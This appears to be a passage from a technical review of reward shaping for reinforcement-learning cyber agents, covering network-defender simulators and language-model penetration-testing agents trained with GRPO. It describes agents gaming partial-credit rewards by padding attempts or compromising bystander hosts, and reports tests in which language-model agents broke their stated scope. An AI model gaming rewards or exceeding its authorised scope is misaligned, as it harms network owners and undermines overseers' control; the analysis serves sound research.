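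The proof therefore assumes that estimates are accurate and that training will not settle on a policy if a slightly different one is never worse and sometimes better. Even then, the guarantee protects less well than a potential does when an agent stops short of the optimum, because a potential keeps the direct route 3.97 ahead of the detour at A, while ADOPS can leave it ahead by an arbitrarily small amount.

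All versions of ADOPS did better than PIES, GRM and PBIM in Montezuma's Revenge. A version that introduces the corrections gradually, as the estimates improve, also beat the unmodified bonus by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038). This evidence comes from one game, where the difficulty is finding any reward at all. Simpler potentials may be enough in the small networks of attack simulators.

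### Sparse and dense rewards for network defenders

The available measurements in cyber simulators are of agents that defend networks. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) tested rescaled penalties, extra positive rewards and a curiosity bonus in CAGE Challenge 2. They found that learning was sensitive to the size of the penalties, but in a later paper the same group called the study's results inconclusive.

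Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, used a simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, with 2 to 50 nodes in a line. A scripted attacker enters at one node and spreads to its neighbours. It attacks in 90 per cent of steps and always succeeds. The defender can scan the network or restore a node, and in some experiments can also place decoys. The researchers compared three rewards:

- sparse positive: 1 for each step with no compromised nodes
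- sparse negative: −1 for each step with every node compromised
- dense: −1 per compromised node at each step.

They trained 25 agents for each combination and scored them all the same way, counting even compromises that the defender had cleaned up before the end of the step. The table gives the average scores for 50 nodes. The best possible score is −0.90 in the first three rows and 0 in the last.

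| Defender's actions | Who acts first | Sparse positive | Sparse negative | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan, restore | Attacker | −0.90 | −19.72 | −7.68 |
| Scan, restore | Defender | −12.68 | −26.48 | −8.30 |
| Scan, restore, decoy | Attacker | −0.90 | −22.84 | −12.53 |
| Scan, restore, decoy | Defender | −1.36 | −24.33 | −8.42 |

The sparse positive reward did best in three of the four settings. The exception is the second row, where the attacker acts last. The network is then clean at the end of a step only if the attacker was idle, so the defender earns its reward in at most 10 per cent of steps. In that setting, the dense reward also did better in networks of 10 and 20 nodes.

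When the attacker acts first, a defender that restores the entry node after every attack leaves no node compromised at the end of any step. This policy earns the maximum under both the sparse positive and the dense reward, so the two rewards share an optimal policy. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* reports that, in the 50-node network with decoys, all 25 agents trained with the sparse positive reward learned this policy and none trained with the dense reward did. The difference came entirely from learning, which a theorem about optimal policies does not cover.

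*Beyond Rewards* adds a dense reward with action penalties, a reward that combines the two sparse ones, a random order of play and a second learning algorithm to the comparison. With decoys available, the average number of compromised nodes across all network sizes and orders of play was 2.00 for the combined sparse reward, 2.69 for the sparse positive reward, 6.29 and 6.21 for the two dense rewards, and 10.29 for the sparse negative reward.

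The gap was much smaller in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE Challenge 2. Agents trained with the sparse positive reward had an average of 1.29 hosts compromised, compared with 1.41 for agents trained with the challenge's standard dense reward. In the worst 5 per cent of episodes, the standard-reward agents did better, with 2.02 hosts compromised against 3.11. The sparse-reward agents allowed far fewer privilege escalations on enterprise servers (1.31 per episode against 21.80), but let the attacker disrupt the operational server more often (0.28 times per episode against 0.03).

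These findings do not show that attackers need only sparse rewards. *Beyond Rewards* attributes part of their success to each episode beginning in or near the goal state, an uncompromised network, so a defender receives the reward before it has learned anything. An attacker begins far from its goal, so its position is closer to that of the defender in the table's second row, where rewards were rare and the dense reward performed better. A designer could give an attacker a similar advantage without changing the reward by starting some training episodes next to the target.

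The attackers in both studies followed scripts, so the results don't show how many hosts a trained attacker would compromise. Neither study included potential-based shaping, and *Beyond Rewards* calls it an open question whether a suitable potential exists when a defender sees only part of the network. The scoring method can still be applied to attackers. The researchers judged every agent by the same count of compromised nodes, whatever reward it had trained on. For an attacker, the equivalent is the number of goal-irrelevant compromises per episode.

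None of the studies discussed here compares the number of hosts compromised by an attack agent trained with a host bounty and by the same agent trained with the potential-based version of that bounty. Such an experiment would need a third agent trained on the goal-only reward, several bounty sizes on both sides of the break-even value, and enough runs to separate the effect from chance (the defender studies used 25). It should count compromised hosts from early in training to the end. If the theory holds, an agent trained with a bounty above the break-even value will compromise more unnecessary hosts as it improves. The agent trained with the potential may compromise many at first, but the number should then fall towards that of the goal-only agent. Designers could use the time this takes to judge whether their training runs are long enough to benefit from the theorem.

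## Language-model attack agents trained on outcomes and milestones

Newer attack agents are large language models that write their own commands and read the results, instead of choosing from a simulator's list of actions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces their development through 81 papers. The latest agents learn from outcomes that a program can check, such as whether the agent captured a flag (a secret text hidden on the target) or gained root privileges. Successful attacks are rare, so the agents need many attempts to learn. The same problem led simulator designers to add rewards for intermediate steps.

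The usual training algorithm for these models gives each attempt a single score and compares it with the scores of other attempts at the same task. Correct potential-based shaping has no effect on this algorithm. Intermediate rewards can affect what the agent learns only if it keeps them at the end of the attempt, and then the policy invariance theorem no longer applies.

### Why correct shaping cancels out in GRPO

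The algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and co-authors published in 2024. The model makes a group of attempts at a task, all from the same starting state. A program gives attempt i a single score, Rᵢ, and the algorithm converts this score into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ

Here μ is the group's average score and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) presents the group average as a replacement for the critic, a second network that older methods train to predict the return. As *ProAS* (2026) explains, plain GRPO gives every step the advantage of the whole attempt, so a useless command in a successful attack gets as much credit as the decisive one.

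Suppose a designer adds potential-based rewards, sets the final potential to zero and adds up the rewards without discounting. The shaping rewards in each attempt sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so

R′ᵢ = Rᵢ − Φ(s₀)

All attempts in the group share s₀. The average therefore also falls by Φ(s₀), and the standard deviation stays the same:

A′ᵢ = [(Rᵢ − Φ(s₀)) − (μ − Φ(s₀))]/σ = Aᵢ

Under GRPO, the shaped agent makes exactly the same updates as the unshaped one, so neither a perfect potential nor a bad one affects learning. (This derivation and the calculations on invented attempts below are original.) The result is stronger than policy invariance, which still allows a potential to make a Q-learning agent learn faster or slower.

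*HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language model, proves policy invariance for this undiscounted form of shaping. Its experiments set all potentials to zero and reward only the quality of the final result.

The cancellation fails if the designer includes a discount factor in the shaping rewards but adds them up without discounting. With γ = 0.99, the attempt's total reward then falls by 1 per cent of the potential of every state the agent passes through. If the potential counted hosts, the agent would lose a little reward at each step for each host it held.

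### Partial credit that the agent keeps

As an example, an agent makes four attempts on the three-host network. It takes the pivot A in all four and the bystander B in two. The base score is 1 for taking the target T and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for actions. The table shows the effect of adding a bounty of 0.1, which the agent keeps, for each host it takes other than T.

| Attempt | Base score | Advantage | Score with bounty | Advantage with bounty |
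|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then T | 1 | +1 | 1.1 | +0.90 |
| A, then B, then T | 1 | +1 | 1.2 | +1.09 |
| A, then failure | 0 | −1 | 0.1 | −1.09 |
| A, then B, then failure | 0 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.90 |

Subtracting the bounty at the end would return the advantages to +1 and −1. When the agent keeps the bounty, each attempt that includes B scores higher than the matching attempt without B, so training makes the agent more likely to break into B.

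Partial credit matters most when every attempt fails. Under the base score, four failures each score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Suppose the agent took no hosts in two of the attempts, only A in the third, and both A and B in the fourth. With the bounty, the advantages are −0.90, −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51. The model learns to take A, which is useful, but it learns most strongly to repeat the attempt that also took B.

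Making the bounty smaller does not weaken this effect, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. At 0.001 per host, the four advantages would be unchanged. If every attempt in a group succeeds, any positive bounty gives the attempts with the detour a positive advantage, and a penalty for the break-in that exceeds the bounty makes that advantage negative. The break-even condition therefore still determines whether training encourages the detour, but the size of the bounty has little effect on how strongly it does.

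*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives failed attempts partial credit because scoring them all 0 provides too little information. The model solves problems by writing code, and a failed attempt's score is the average similarity between its code and the code of successful attempts. In an attack task, this rule would reward failed attempts for resembling successful ones, including any unnecessary host compromises.

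Partial credit can change which policy is best even if every success scores higher than every failure. Suppose a success scores 1. One plan takes T in 70 per cent of attempts and scores 0 when it fails. A second plan first compromises hosts that the agent does not need, takes T in only 60 per cent of attempts, and scores 0.5 when it fails. The first plan averages 0.70 and the second 0.80.

Some work claims policy invariance for a shaping reward that doesn't cancel out by the end of the episode. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a bonus for the model's reasoning as the potential. The bonus is zero for the question, so the shaping rewards add up to the bonus for the finished response. But a finished response is a final state, so its potential should be zero to guarantee invariance. If two correct responses have different bonuses, they are no longer equally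 good, and the set of optimal policies has changed.

*TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, makes a more cautious claim. It rewards the change in a potential between the reasoning before a tool call and the reasoning after it. The paper uses the theorem to justify this form of reward but does not treat it as a guarantee for the whole method, partly because the reward is applied to whole attempts under GRPO. The reward can affect training because it is a single difference in potential that no later terms cancel.

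### Credit for single steps

Shaping can affect training if the algorithm credits each step separately, for example with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. As with Q-values, potential-based shaping lowers this sum by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so on average it favours none of them. But it can make the credit less noisy if Φ(s) is close to the agent's expected score from s. This speeds up learning without changing the agent's objective.

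A second option is to credit an action only with the change in potential that it causes. *PGPO* (2026) similarly estimates potentials from statistics on groups of attempts and uses the differences in potential between steps as advantages. The credit reaches the action sooner, but the negative shaping reward that cancels the earlier gains at the end does not count against the actions that earned them.

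For example, with a potential of 0.1 for each host, entering B earns 0.1 and a useless scan earns 0. The later deduction lowers the credit for taking T to 0.8, but the credit for entering B remains 0.1. An agent that cannot yet reach T would learn to prefer an irrelevant break-in to a harmless scan.

This problem disappears if the potential equals the agent's chance of success, because entering B does not change that chance. But estimates of that chance from small groups of attempts can be wrong. Suppose eight attempts take A, and four of these also take B. If three of the four attempts with B succeed, and two of the four without it, the estimated chance of success is 0.625 after taking A and 0.75 after also taking B. Entering B then receives a credit of 0.125 by luck.

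### Comparing rewards for privilege escalation

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) compares four rewards for training Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, on the real attack task of privilege escalation. The agent starts with an ordinary account on a Linux machine and has to become root. The test verifies success with a random secret in a file that belongs to root.

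Normann and colleagues considered rewarding intermediate progress, but they had no reliable way to verify it across different kinds of weakness. Instead, they first trained the model on 2,000 successful attempts by a larger one. Their model then solved 76 per cent of held-out practice tasks, often enough to learn from outcomes alone.

The basic reward is 1 for becoming root and −1 for failing. The round bonus adds 1 − H/20 after a success, where H is the round in which the agent became root. A round is one response from the model and the execution of its commands, and training allows 20 rounds per attempt. The cost bonus adds at most 0.1 after a success, and it is larger when the model and its commands took less time. All four versions also deduct 0.05, at most once per attempt, for an invalid or missing command.

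The training algorithm resembles GRPO but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the cost bonus stays small relative to the reward for success. Normann and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with each reward, tested the model every 100 steps on 100 runs, and selected the best checkpoint (saved version).

| Reward | Selected step | Success within 5 rounds | Success within 20 rounds | Success within 20 rounds at step 1,000 |
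|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 200 | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| Outcome and round bonus | 400 | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| Outcome and cost bonus | 300 | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| Outcome and both bonuses | 200 | 63% | 87% | 79% |

The selected checkpoints differ by only 3 points, but by step 1,000 the round bonus had lowered success by 8 points, from 83 to 75 per cent without the cost bonus and from 87 to 79 per cent with it. With 100 runs per figure, either difference alone could be due to chance. Combined, they are about two standard errors from zero, without allowing for variation between training runs.

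Agents trained with the round bonus often tried familiar exploits in the first round, before they had any evidence that these would work. Normann and colleagues suggest that the bonus encouraged this shortcut. With all four rewards, success stayed high on the training tasks but fell on the held-back tasks, which points to overfitting.

Shaping theory explains part of this. Every success scores higher than every failure, but the round bonus can change the best policy by making speed more valuable than reliability. An agent that always succeeds in round 18 earns 1.1. An agent that either succeeds in round 2 or fails earns more on average if it succeeds at least 73 per cent of the time. The cost bonus is at most 0.1, so it could make up for losing only about 5 per cent of successes. However, the theorem concerns the best policy for the training tasks, and the measured loss was on unfamiliar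 tasks.

On a separate benchmark of 12 scenarios, the version with the cost bonus became root within 20 rounds in 93.3 per cent of runs, compared with 40.8 per cent for the original model. All eight of its failures were in a scenario whose type of weakness the researchers had left out of training. In these runs, the agent usually became root inside a new container, an isolated environment on the machine, but not on the machine itself. It got no reward for this, but would have if the milestone had been root access anywhere.

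Each run has only one target machine, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the four rewards leads to collateral compromise. According to He and colleagues, this limitation is common because the capture-the-flag (CTF) platforms that many researchers use for training and testing typically present a single target that the agent does not have to find. An agent with a perfect score on such a platform might still break into every machine it could reach on a larger network.

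### Milestones in Mastermind and Pentest-R1

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Mastermind*, reward intermediate progress on a different security task. The agent receives the source code of a program with a known type of vulnerability and has to construct an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. A trainable model writes a short plan, and a second model, which does not change during training, carries it out. The main part of the plan's score depends on the highest of eight milestones reached:

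| Milestone | Reward | log(1 + reward) |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful progress | 0 | 0 |
| Located the vulnerable code | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Constructed an input | 1.5 | 0.916 |
| Submitted the input | 2.5 | 1.253 |
| Server accepted the input | 4 | 1.609 |
| Program ran without crashing | 5.5 | 1.872 |
| Input caused the wrong crash | 8 | 2.197 |
| Reproduced the vulnerability | 12 | 2.565 |

Training uses the last column, plus a small bonus for short plans and a penalty for timeouts and invalid output. It then normalises the scores within groups of eight plans for the same task.

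These milestones all concern one program and one input, so an agent earns no reward for gaining access to any host. Because the score depends only on the highest milestone reached, the agent cannot accumulate reward by completing extra steps. A reward machine that gives a reward only once per stage limits the total reward in a similar way.

The milestones could still change which plan is best, because the agent keeps the partial credit. Du and colleagues made the later steps larger so that full success would dominate, but the logarithm removes much of this difference. The last step adds 0.368, less than the 0.405 for locating the vulnerable code. A plan that always causes the wrong crash never succeeds, but it scores 2.197. A plan that reproduces the vulnerability 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise only gets its input accepted, averages slightly less, at 2.183.

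The planner still improved in the experiments. With three models carrying out the plans on 200 test tasks each, the trained planner led to 431 full reproductions, compared with 352 for the untrained planner. Wrong crashes fell from 62 to 35.

*Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that is easier to exploit. An eight-billion-parameter model first learns to imitate expert attacks and then practises on capture-the-flag tasks, with four attempts per task and eight turns per attempt. The model earns 1.0 for the flag and 0.1 for each valid command that runs successfully. It loses 0.1 for each malformed or failed command and 0.2 if the attempt ends with a wrong flag. *Pentest-R1* sums these amounts and applies the resulting advantage to everything the agent wrote.

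The agent earns 0.1 for each successful command, whether or not the command helps. An agent that finds the flag on its second turn earns at most 1.1, but if it runs six extra harmless commands before taking the flag, it earns 1.7. An agent that runs eight successful commands and never finds the flag earns 0.8, while one that finds it on the last turn after five failed commands and two successful ones earns 0.7. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer attempts and delayed endings.

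On a network with several machines, an agent could collect the extra reward by breaking into a bystander, because each successful command in the attack would earn 0.1 whatever machine it targeted. The reward neither favours break-ins over other commands nor discourages them. The CTF tasks cannot show this effect either.

The results do not show whether the agent learned to prolong its attempts. Training raised its success rate on the 33 penetration-testing tasks in AutoPenBench from 3.0 to 24.2 per cent, or from one task to eight. Its token use on another benchmark fell by 31 per cent, which suggests more direct attempts, but most of those tokens were reasoning rather than commands. Comparing the number of commands per successful attempt with and without the reward of 0.1 would test the prediction directly.

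### Out-of-scope actions and training rewards

In tests by Caldwell and colleagues where no authorised route led to the goal, language-model agents often broke the stated scope. An analyst cannot use shaping theory to determine whether an intermediate reward contributed to these violations without knowing the model's training rewards. With those rewards, the analyst could determine whether unnecessary break-ins were optimal during training by checking whether agents kept any reward for gaining access, how heavily necessary actions were penalised, and when attempts ended.

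However, a reward for the outcome alone could also lead to such violations. In those tests, the agents could get the secret code only by breaking a rule, so that step was useful but unauthorised, like the break-in at the supplier's server. Potential-based shaping would not change a preference for such steps.

The theory is also of little use for predicting how a model behaves outside its training tasks. An agent may keep a habit from training in an evaluation that doesn't reward it, much as the agents trained with the round bonus tried familiar exploits on new machines.

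A designer can add a penalty for leaving the scope that later shaping terms do not cancel, but GRPO's comparison within groups limits this remedy too. If one attempt out of eight leaves the scope, the penalty lowers its advantage, and training makes that behaviour less likely. If all eight leave and receive the same penalty, their advantages do not change, so the penalty has no effect until at least one attempt stays within the scope.
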